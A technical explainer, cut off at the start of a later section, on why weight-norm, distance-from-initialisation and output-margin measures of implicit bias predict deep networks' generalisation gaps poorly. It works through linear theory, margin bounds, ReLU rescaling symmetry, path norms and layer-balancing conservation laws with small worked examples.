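# Why norm and margin measures of implicit bias do not predict the generalisation gap of deep networks

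## The two measures and the linear theory they come from

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that also fit the training data, even though no explicit penalty favours them. It matters because a modern neural network usually has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples perfectly, but some do much better than others on new data. For linear models, theorists have worked out which solution training reaches, and two quantities describe it well: how far the weights moved from their starting values, and by how much the model's output separates the classes. Researchers applied both quantities to deep networks, hoping to predict how well a trained network handles new data, but the predictions are mostly poor. The reasons are easiest to see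 by comparison with the linear case.

### Errors, networks and settings

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as an image. Its training error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels, and its test error is the same fraction on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it made no mistakes on the training images. It still mislabelled 8.9% of the held-out images, so its gap was about 8.9 percentage points.

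A network can reach zero training error and still generalise badly. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, stress that the same network design can reach zero training error on true labels and on random ones. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so a ten-class network that has memorised them will get about 90% of new examples wrong. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in generalisation, and the explanation has to involve the values those weights take after training.

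The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and every hidden unit then outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum that reaches it. Written out for l layers, the network is

f(x) = Wₗ σ(Wₗ₋₁ ··· σ(W₁x)),

where σ is the max(0, z) operation. The last layer produces one number per class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number. Training starts from some initial weights, usually small and random. Gradient descent then repeats one operation: compute a loss, which is a smooth score of how badly the network fits the training data, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest.

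Hyperparameters are the choices someone makes before training begins. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven of them across more than 10,000 networks: the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size (how many examples each step uses), the network's depth and width, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), dropout (switching off random units during training) and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Networks trained with different hyperparameters have different generalisation gaps. A measure is useful to the extent that it can sort these networks by gap without using test data.

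### Distance and margin

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, write the two measures in their simplest form. The Frobenius distance is

d(W) = √( ‖W₁ − W₁⁰‖² + ··· + ‖Wₗ − Wₗ⁰‖² ),

where Wᵢ⁰ holds the weights of layer i before training and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the first layer of a two-layer network moved by 3 and the second by 4, then d(W) = 5. This is ordinary straight-line distance between two long lists of numbers. When the starting weights are all zero, it is simply the norm, or length, of the final list. Jiang and colleagues leave out the square root, which changes no ranking.

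The output margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival. Suppose a network outputs 5.0 for "cat", 3.4 for "dog" and 2.1 for "ship". If the picture shows a cat, the margin is 1.6. If it shows a dog, the margin is −1.6, and a negative margin means a wrong label. Li and colleagues average over the training set:

γ(W) = mean over training examples of ( fₖ(x) − max fⱼ(x) over j ≠ k ),

where k is the correct class of x.

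Other studies summarise the same per-example margins differently. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile as a robust substitute for the minimum, which a single odd image can determine for the whole training set. Neyshabur and colleagues plot results for the 5th percentile, and found their qualitative results almost unchanged when the share of examples allowed below the margin ranged from 0.1% to 10%. The mean can be much further from the minimum, which is the quantity used in the linear theory below. If nine of ten examples have margin 9 and the other has margin 0.5, the mean is 8.15 and the minimum is 0.5.

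### Regression: the nearest solution that fits

Distance from the starting point comes from linear regression, where the model predicts a number w·x and the loss is the squared error. The smallest interesting case has two weights and one training example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. Any w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero training error, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5), (3, 1) and (1, 2). These weights can give different predictions on other inputs. For the input (1, 0), the weights (5, 0) predict 5 and the weights (1, 2) predict 1.

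Gradient descent from w = (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). The gradient of (w·x − 5)² is 2(w·x − 5)x, which is a multiple of x for any w, so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). They cannot reach the solution (5, 0), which is not on that line. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error each time.

The point they reach is also the closest solution to the start. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for some number s. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the solution's squared length is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. The weights (1, 2) have length about 2.24, while (5, 0), where s = 2, has length 5.

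*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general argument. With many examples, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can only change the starting weights by adding another such sum. Exactly one solution that fits the data can be reached this way, and it is the one nearest the starting point. Provided training converges, the learning rate and batch size do not affect which solution it reaches. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes no difference either if training starts from zero.

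The solution depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), which predicts 0 for the training input, gradient descent on the toy problem ends at (3, 1). The natural measure is therefore distance from initialisation, and only sometimes the plain norm. The solution also depends on the optimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues take the same input (1, 2), with target 1, and run natural gradient descent, which reshapes each step with a matrix that depends on the current weights. Different learning rates then lead to different solutions. So the minimum-distance result holds for gradient descent and its close relatives, but not for every method that fits the data.

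### Classification: the widest separation

In classification with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a linear model predicts the sign of w·x. The output margin of an example is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the example moves away from the boundary on the correct side. The usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every training example a positive margin.

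The minimum-distance result has no counterpart here, because there is no finite solution to be near. The logistic loss is positive at every finite margin, and doubling a separating w doubles all the margins and lowers the loss again. So the weights grow without limit, and d(W) grows with them. The predictions, however, depend only on the direction of w, and Soudry and colleagues showed that the direction settles down. After t steps of gradient descent, with a small enough learning rate and any starting point,

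w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin separator, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a fixed length. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The normalised weights therefore converge to the direction of ŵ.

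Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin separator because of how the loss behaves at large margins, where an example with margin m contributes to the gradient with weight close to e^(−m). Suppose that along the current direction one example has margin 1 per unit of weight length and another has 1.5. When the weights have length 10, the closer example has e⁵ ≈ 150 times as much weight in the gradient, and at length 20 it has about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors. The weight vector therefore approaches a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

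Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with 16 points in the plane. The positive support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative ones are their mirror images through the origin. The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and gives each support vector a margin of exactly 1. By the theorem, the length of the weights grows roughly as 0.71 log t, ignoring the bounded remainder, so it is about 4.9 after a thousand steps and 9.8 after a million. Between those two points, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand because it shrinks like 1/t, while the error in the direction only halves because it shrinks like 1/log t.

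Despite this slow convergence, the limit may have some relevance to training runs of ordinary length. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that gradient descent roughly aligns with the maximum-margin direction much earlier than the asymptotic rate suggests. How close this early alignment is depends on the data. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the largest margin a unit-length separator can achieve is 0.25, the paper typically guarantees fast alignment to within about 60 degrees, compared with about 76 degrees from the classical perceptron analysis. Alignment in simulations is better than this guarantee, but close alignment still takes very long.

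The result extends to more than two classes. The multi-class version of ŵ minimises the total squared length of the class vectors, subject to the correct class scoring at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. This constraint sets a lower bound on the output margin defined above, so γ, the minimum or a low percentile of that margin, comes directly from this theorem.

The maximum-margin result is also a theorem about gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues stretched one coordinate of their dataset by a factor of 20 and trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. After two million passes over the data, Adam had separated the classes but had not reached the maximum-margin separator. Later work that Bao surveys shows that Adam and several other optimisers also tend to maximise a margin, but with the length of w measured by a different norm.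 Even for a linear model, the right measure of weight size therefore depends on a hyperparameter, the choice of optimiser.

Because the weights keep growing logarithmically, the loss on any held-out example that the maximum-margin separator gets wrong keeps rising, although the predicted label stays the same. In the CIFAR-10 run, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 after 50 passes over the data to 27.5 after 4,000. The loss on held-out images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A raw norm therefore depends partly on how long the network was trained. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that in networks trained to zero error, the norm mostly reflects how far the optimisation ran, and that comparing two models requires taking the scale of their outputs into account, for instance through the margin.

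### The margin bound

What connects either quantity to the generalisation gap is a family of theorems called margin bounds. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace them to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor in 1999, with an improvement by Bartlett and Mendelson in 2002. Draw n training examples at random, with inputs of length at most R. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every weight vector w and every threshold γ in the range the theorem covers,

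test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + c·( R‖w‖/(γ√n) + √(log(e/δ)/n) ),

where c is a constant. If every training example has a margin above γ, the share is zero and so is the training error. Apart from the small term for bad luck in the draw, the gap is then at most of order R‖w‖/(γ√n).

If inputs have length at most 1, the weight vector has length 10, margins are above 2 and there are 10,000 training examples, the expression gives 1 × 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points, up to the constant. Halving the margin would double this to ten points, and quadrupling the training set would instead halve it to 2.5. The expression doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the guarantee is the same for a model with a hundred input features as for one with a million. This made norms and margins attractive for neural networks, where bounds based on counting weights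 are useless. *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, derives bounds of this kind from sharp estimates of the complexity of classes of linear predictors whose weight vectors have limited length.

Larsen and Schalburg describe one way to prove such a bound before improving on it. The proof uses the margin relative to the size of the weights and inputs, g = γ/(R‖w‖), which is 0.2 in the example. It projects the weights and inputs at random into a space of k dimensions and rounds the projected weights to a grid. This shifts each margin a little, but if k is somewhat larger than 1/g², few examples shift by enough to matter. The grid has only about e^(ck) points, so a finite set of classifiers replaces the infinite one, and the worst gap over a finite set of this size is of order √(k/n). Substituting k ≈ 1/g² gives 1/(g√n), which is R‖w‖/(γ√n) again. The bound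 is smaller for a wide margin because the rounding can be coarser, which leaves fewer classifiers to distinguish.

When every training example clears the margin, Larsen and Schalburg's bound sharpens to order log(e·g²n)/(g²n), which is about 0.017 in the example instead of 0.05, again up to constants. They also show that their bound is tight, meaning that no better guarantee is possible for some data distributions. This worst-case result does not imply that, of two classifiers on the same data, the one with the larger ‖w‖/γ must have the larger gap. Anyone who ranks models by this ratio is hoping that real data are orderly enough for the bound and the gap to move together.

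Even in linear models, the maximum-margin separator generalises well only if the data allow a large margin. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied data with noisy labels and more weights than examples, where gradient descent can fit even the noise. In a simulation with 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, test error came close to the best achievable level partway through training, then rose as the model began to fit every label. They also proved that, for a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best achievable error, while gradient descent stopped at the right moment needs only polynomially many. These results are consistent with the margin bound, because fitting noise reduces the relative margin and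 the bound allows a large generalisation gap when that margin is small.

The same paper gives a reason to consider the norm when training stops early, because stopping early acts much like a limit on the norm. Wu and colleagues compared the path of gradient descent with the solutions given by an explicit penalty on ‖w‖², both for logistic regression and for smooth convex problems generally. At matching points, the two differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

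### Why both measures make sense in a linear model

The generalisation gap depends only on a model's predictions, while distance and margin depend on its weights and raw outputs. The two measures can therefore track the gap only if the predictions determine their values. In a linear model with two classes, the predictions very nearly do, because of two facts.

Each linear function has exactly one weight vector. If w·x = v·x for every input x, then setting x to (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on shows that w and v agree in every coordinate. The function's norm and its distance from a given starting point are therefore well defined.

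Only the overall scale of w remains free. Multiplying w by a positive number c changes no predicted label, but it multiplies both the norm and the margin by c, so the ratio ‖w‖/γ does not change. In the 16-point example, ŵ has length 0.71 and smallest margin 1. Ten times ŵ has length 7.1 and smallest margin 10, so the ratio is still 0.71. The margin bound depends on the norm and the margin only through this ratio, so its guarantee stays the same however long training has scaled up the weights.

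In a ReLU network with two or more layers, many weight settings give the same function. d(W) and γ are also often reported separately, so the scale of the weights does not cancel. Versions of the margin theorem exist for some deep networks, but when Li and colleagues tested the two measures on ResNet18, a standard image network, both correlated only weakly with the generalisation gap. This raises the question of what the norm and margin still measure in deep networks.

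## How rescaling weights changes the norm but not the network

A ReLU network can compute the same function with many different weight settings, largely because its hidden units satisfy max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive number c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels that factor. This changes the weights, and usually their distance from initialisation, but leaves every output of the network the same.

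### Rescaling layers and units

In a two-layer network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), replace W₁ by cW₁ and W₂ by W₂/c. Then

(W₂/c) σ(cW₁x) = (W₂/c) · c · σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The same rescaling works for any two neighbouring layers of a deeper network. If the hidden units have biases (constants added to their weighted sums), the biases in the first of the two layers must also be multiplied by c. The factor has to be positive, because a negative one would switch off the active units and switch on the inactive ones. Multiplying only the last layer by a factor above 1 makes the outputs grow, because no other layer cancels the factor.

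Each hidden unit can also have its own factor. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by c and all the weights out of it by 1/c leaves the next layer's input unchanged. A network with five hidden layers of 512 units has 2,560 independent unit factors, compared with only five independent factors when whole layers are rescaled.

Li and colleagues object to d(W) because doubling W₁ and halving W₂ doesn't change the function but does, in general, change the distance. The smallest network with this problem has one input, one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x). When both weights are positive, the function depends only on their product. Suppose training starts at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1).

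| Final weights | Output for x = 1 | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 1.41 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 2.83 |

The network at (2, 2) is closer to the start, (1, 1), than the one at (3, 3). Rescaling the first network to (4, 1) reverses the order without changing either function. Rescaling it to (400, 0.01) puts its weights about 399 from the start. Rescaling can make this distance arbitrarily large, but no positive weights with product 4 are closer to the start than (2, 2).

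Rescaling has the same effect in a larger network. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They then made 20 rescaled copies, drawing a random factor for each hidden unit; about two-thirds of the factors were between 0.37 and 2.7. The copies had the same outputs to numerical precision. Their squared norm averaged 2,769, with a standard deviation of 1,016, compared with 134 for the version with balanced incoming and outgoing weights.

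Pal and Rai also reversed a ranking this way. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, using an approximate marginal likelihood. This score is used to choose between models from training data alone, and its usual approximation depends on the norm of the weights and the curvature of the loss. With both networks in balanced form, the narrower one ranked higher. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one only slightly, the wider one ranked higher in all 400 comparisons. When they rescaled both equally strongly, the order almost never changed. So a ranking can stay the same under considerable rescaling if every network is rescaled by about the same amount.

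Like rescaling, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Suppose one unit starts with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3, and another with 2 and 4. Swapping them before any training changes four weights by 1 each, so d(W) = 2, while the plain norm stays the same. Distance from initialisation was the more natural measure in linear regression, but here it is more sensitive than the norm to changes that don't affect the function.

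### Products of norms and the path norm

One fix is to multiply the layers' norms instead of adding their squares. Layer rescaling multiplies one norm by c and divides the next by c, so the product stays the same. In the scalar example, the product is 4 at both (2, 2) and (4, 1), and 9 at (3, 3), so it ranks the weight settings in the same order as the functions they compute.

The product does not survive unit rescaling. Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with

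W₁ = diag(1, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1),

so that f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Both layers have Frobenius norm √2, and the product is 2. Now multiply the weights into the first hidden unit by 3 and divide the weight out of it by 3. The first layer becomes diag(3, 1), with norm √10, and the second becomes (1/3, 1), with norm √10/3. The product is 10/3, or about 3.33. For a general factor c it is c + 1/c, which has no upper limit. The product of spectral norms, another common choice, rises from 1.41 to 3.16 in the same example.

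The product fails because a layer's norm pools all of its units. The large incoming weight of the first unit and its small outgoing weight still cancel in the function, but they no longer cancel once each has been added to the other unit's weights. The path norm avoids this by multiplying first and adding afterwards. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to one output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, write the path norm as

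Ω(W) = √( p₁² + p₂² + ··· + p_M² ),

where p₁, …, p_M are the values of all M paths.

Rescaling hidden units does not change the path norm Ω. Rescaling one unit by c multiplies its incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c. A path through the unit contains exactly one weight of each kind, so its value is multiplied by c · (1/c) = 1. A path that avoids the unit contains none of the changed weights. No path value changes, so Ω stays the same. Repeating the argument for each rescaled unit covers any combination of units. In the example, two paths have value 1 and the other two have value 0. After the rescaling, the first path has value 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the path norm is still √2.

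ResNet18 has about 10⁵³ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026), but Ω can be computed without listing them. If we square every weight, remove the max(0, z) operations and feed in an input of all ones, the outputs add up to Ω². In the rescaled example, the squared first layer turns (1, 1) into (9, 1), and the squared second layer turns that into 9/9 + 1 = 2, so Ω = √2.

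*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) considers the largest norm of the weights into any single unit, which is useful to limit during training but changes under rescaling. The minimum of this quantity over all rescaled versions of a network is the path norm, apart from a power that depends on depth. In the example, multiplying both hidden units by about 1.19 gives both hidden units and the output unit an incoming norm of about 1.19, and the square of that norm is the path norm, 1.41.

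Even so, the function does not determine the path norm. We can add two hidden units to the example that both compute max(0, 10x₁), one with outgoing weight +1 and the other with −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the function stays the same, but Ω rises from 1.41 to 14.2. Different functions can also have the same path values. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the scalar network both give a path value of 1, but the first network outputs max(0, x) and the second −max(0, −x). According to Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, the path values and the signs of the weights together determine the function.

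Zheng and colleagues point out that the path norm has another weakness because its paths are not independent. A network with three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has five weights and six paths, but the values of two paths can be computed from the other four, the basis paths, by multiplying and dividing. The path norm therefore counts some information repeatedly, and more so in larger networks. In their experiments, a bound based on the path norm tracked the generalisation gap less well as networks became wider and deeper, while a bound based on basis paths kept tracking it. Invariance to rescaling removes one defect of a measure, but the measure can still change with training settings and predict the gap poorly.

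### Resetting layers of trained networks

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies the rescaling argument to measures computed from a network's weights alone. Some researchers use such measures to judge the quality of trained models and their individual layers. The paper's first theorem covers several measures, including the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and their logarithms. It shows that, in a two-layer ReLU network, layer rescaling can move a layer's measure above or below any target value. This is because multiplying W₁ by b multiplies every eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ by b².

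Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging the measures over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is only partly right. The average of the two squared Frobenius norms has no upper limit, but it can never fall below the product of the two norms. The average of the log-norms does not change under layer rescaling, because one layer's log-norm rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, but it can change under unit rescaling. In the example with two hidden units, the factors 3 and 1/3 raise the Frobenius norm of each layer from 1.41 to 3.02, which also raises the average of their logarithms.

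The theorem covers exact rescalings applied by hand, but the experiments in the same paper change trained networks more drastically. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with an average test accuracy of 96.8%. They then replaced one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In one version they reset the layer to its values from before training. In the other they re-randomised it, drawing new values from the distribution used for initialisation.

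Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Resetting the second or sixth lowered it by between 6 and 7 points, and resetting the first lowered it by 40. Re-randomising any of the six layers reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten digits.

Resetting a layer returns its weights to their initial values, so the term ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖² becomes zero and the layer no longer contributes to d(W). Resetting one of the six layers would reduce d(W) by 9% if all of them had moved equally far, and by half if that layer had accounted for three-quarters of the squared distance. After a reset of a middle layer, 96% to 97% of the predictions matched the original network's, so much of the movement that d(W) measures there had little effect on the predicted labels. Unlike an exact rescaling, however, the reset does change the network's outputs, and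 the test loss rose by 0.30 to 0.36.

Comparing a reset layer with a re-randomised one favours distance from initialisation over the plain norm. Under the paper's initial distribution, a middle layer has a Frobenius norm of about 13.1 whether it is reset to its original values or drawn again. Resetting it keeps accuracy near 95%, while re-randomising it destroys accuracy. The distance is zero for the reset layer and about 18.5 for the re-randomised one. The other layers adapted during training to this layer's particular initial values, and only the distance takes those values into account.

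In larger networks even this advantage can disappear. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised single layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and of two versions of the language model GPT-2. For many of these layers, this changed the distance a great deal but barely affected accuracy. A likely reason is that these architectures have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, so the layer only adds a correction. But ResNet34, an image network that also has skip connections, was much less robust to re-randomisation. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, re-randomising a layer reduced accuracy from 47.7% to between 32% and 42% on average, depending on the type of layer.

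These experiments replace one layer at a time, so they do not show that a network could lose the training of several layers at once without harm. They also do not show whether the rest of d(W), the movement that does matter, is related to the generalisation gap.

### How training balances the layers

Rescaling proves that d(W) is not a property of the function, but not that trained networks differ from one another by large rescalings. In the scalar example, we moved the weights from (2, 2) to (4, 1) by hand. If training always ended at about the same place among the weight settings that compute the same function, d(W) could still rank the functions correctly.

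There is a good reason to expect something like this. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that for ReLU networks it conserves the difference between neighbouring layers' squared norms:

‖Wₗ₊₁‖² − ‖Wₗ‖² = constant.

The short proof in Medeiros (2026), *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, uses the rescaling symmetry itself. The loss L has the same value at (cWₗ, Wₗ₊₁/c) for every c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

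⟨Wₗ, ∇ₗL⟩ = ⟨Wₗ₊₁, ∇ₗ₊₁L⟩,

where ∇ₗL is the gradient for layer l and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Under gradient flow, the squared norm of layer l changes at the rate −2⟨Wₗ, ∇ₗL⟩. The two layers therefore gain or lose squared norm at the same rate, and the difference between them stays fixed. Du and colleagues also proved this for each hidden unit separately, with the squared norms of its incoming and outgoing weights. They extended the result for layers to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

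Gradient flow on the scalar network conserves w₂² − w₁², which is zero at the starting point (1, 1). Gradient flow can therefore reach (2, 2) or (3, 3) but not (4, 1). On the line w₁ = w₂, the distance from the start is √2·|√p − 1|, where p is the product of the weights, so when p is at least 1, a larger distance means a steeper function. The reversal in the table cannot happen among networks that gradient flow trains from this starting point.

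This defence of d(W) depends on the initialisation. With a small initialisation, as Du and colleagues point out, the differences start near zero and stay there, so the layers remain balanced. Ordinary initialisations need not be balanced. In the MNIST networks above, the last hidden layer starts with a squared norm of about 171 and the output layer with about 3.3, and gradient flow would preserve that difference of about 167. This is harmless when comparing networks that all start the same way, but it matters when the starts differ. For example, the weights (10, 0.1) give the same initial function as (1, 1). Gradient flow from (10, 0.1) to the function with product 4 ends at about (10.01, 0.40), a distance of 0.30, compared with 1.41 from (1, 1). The distances differ even though both runs have the same initial and final functions and no weights are rescaled after training.

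Real training takes finite steps, and these break the conservation law slightly. Medeiros shows that one step with learning rate η changes the difference by exactly

η² ( ‖∇ₗ₊₁L‖² − ‖∇ₗL‖² ).

The terms of order η cancel, for the same reason as in gradient flow. With a very small learning rate, the differences in Medeiros's experiments drifted by less than 0.003%. The total drift over a training run grew as a power of the learning rate, with an exponent between about 1.1 and 1.6 depending on the loss, architecture and width. With an exponent of 1.16, a learning rate ten times larger gives about 14 times as much drift.

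Weight decay has a stronger effect. It favours a small total squared norm, and among layer rescalings that give the same function, the total is smallest when the two layers have equal norms. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a scalar problem with two weights a and b, weight decay of strength λ shrinks a² − b² by the factor e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a common setting, the difference falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 23,000 steps, or 59 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the largest value that Li and colleagues used, this would take more than a million steps. Momentum would shorten both times. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows more generally that, for the building blocks of modern networks trained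 with weight decay, the quantities that gradient flow would otherwise conserve are zero at the optimum.

Das and colleagues also tested how long the initial scale persists in a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples for each step) at a low learning rate, the final norm stayed tied to the initial norm. All the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Adam brought the norms close together, and test accuracy then varied by only 4.3 points. With SGD at a larger learning rate and with strong weight decay, it varied by 0.3 points. So the norm can be informative about the gap when runs differ in initial scale and training does not erase that difference,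 and in this experiment a larger norm went with a larger gap.

Random batches also create an imbalance between layers. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) derives that SGD with finite steps tends towards a compromise between layers with equal norms and layers with equally large gradients. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) reports a clear imbalance in ReLU autoencoders, which compress their input in one layer and reconstruct it in the next. SGD left the reconstructing layer with the larger weights. This systematic imbalance need not cancel when networks are compared, because it depends on the step size and the gradient noise, which differ between the networks people want to rank.

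Pal and Rai's results suggest that how unbalanced a trained network is depends on its architecture. They used rescaling to improve a method that estimates the uncertainty of a trained network's predictions. Balancing the weights first made almost no difference for the last layers of three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, because those weights were already close to balance. For a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whose trained weights were far enough from balance to matter, it reduced the calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) from 0.248 to 0.130. The ResNets also have normalisation layers, which remove part of the rescaling freedom, so rescaling is probably not the main reason d(W) predicts the gap poorly in ResNet18.

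### Removing the freedom before measuring

One way to remove the ambiguity is to choose one of the equivalent weight settings and measure only that one. Pal and Rai do this by visiting each hidden unit in turn. If the unit's incoming weights have norm s and its outgoing weights have norm t, they multiply the incoming weights by √(t/s) and divide the outgoing weights by the same number, which makes both norms √(st). In the example with two hidden units, the rescaled unit has s = 3 and t = 1/3, so the factor is 1/3 and the unit returns to its original weights. Balancing one layer disturbs its neighbours, so deeper networks need repeated sweeps. In the experiments, the procedure always converged within 200 sweeps.

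Balancing the weights gives the version of the network with the smallest norm. In the scalar example, balancing both the initial and the final weights also stops the distance between them from depending on how they were scaled. (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1) and (4, 1) becomes (2, 2), so the distance is 1.41 for any rescaling of either pair. Swapping hidden units can still change the distance without changing the function.

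Balance is only one possible convention. Another gives every unit an incoming norm of 1, and a third gives every unit an outgoing norm of 1. Pal and Rai use the training data to select the convention. For the Fashion-MNIST network, they selected one between incoming norm 1 and full balance, which gave a squared norm of 140 rather than the minimum of 134. All their conventions make the measure invariant to rescaling, but its value depends on which one they adopt.

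Lebeurrier and colleagues choose a representative to speed up training instead. Gradient descent can change the function at different rates from two equivalent starting points. In the scalar network, the product w₁w₂ changes at a rate proportional to w₁² + w₂², so it initially moves 50 times as fast from (10, 0.1) as from (1, 1). Their method, PathCond, rescales the weights so that gradient descent matches direct adjustment of the path values as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, using it once at initialisation gave the same accuracy as the baseline in two-thirds as many passes over the data. An older approach, *Path-SGD* (2015), changes the optimiser instead. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that ordinary gradient descent limits how far the weights move in each step, while Path-SGD limits how far the path values move, which makes its updates invariant to rescaling.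 The scale of the weights can therefore influence which function training finds, even though rescaling them leaves the network's current function unchanged.

Rouchouse and colleagues remove the freedom to rescale weights from PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds, which apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights. These bounds use a distribution P over weights, chosen before seeing the data, and a second distribution Q, chosen afterwards and typically centred on the trained weights. The bound on the average gap grows roughly as √(KL/n), where n is the number of training examples and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P.

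The divergence compares distributions over weights, so rescaling changes it. Rouchouse and colleagues show this with the scalar network. Let P be normal with mean zero and variance 1 for each weight, and let Q be normal with centre (w₁, w₂) and standard deviations |w₁| and |w₂|. At (1, 1) the divergence is 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 moves Q's centre to (10, 0.1) and raises the divergence to 99, although the networks drawn from Q compute the same functions as before.

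The bound provably remains valid if the divergence compares distributions over path values and signs instead of weights. This divergence is never larger than the original, because merging equivalent weight settings cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. But it is impractical to compute, because the product of several normally distributed weights is not normally distributed and different paths share weights. A practical substitute is the smallest divergence that any fixed rescaling of the units can achieve, which lies between the path divergence and the original. For the usual choice of P, this minimum is unique, and adjusting one unit at a time converges to it.

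They tested the substitute on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, as the square root would suggest. Some bounds fell below 100% error, above which they guarantee nothing. Part of the improvement may come from rescaling the random perturbations, so it does not directly measure how unbalanced the trained weights were. The experiments show that ignoring the symmetry makes this kind of guarantee much looser than it needs to be. Tighter guarantees for individual networks do not necessarily rank networks better by their generalisation gaps, which would need a separate test.

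## How scaling the output changes the margin but not the predictions

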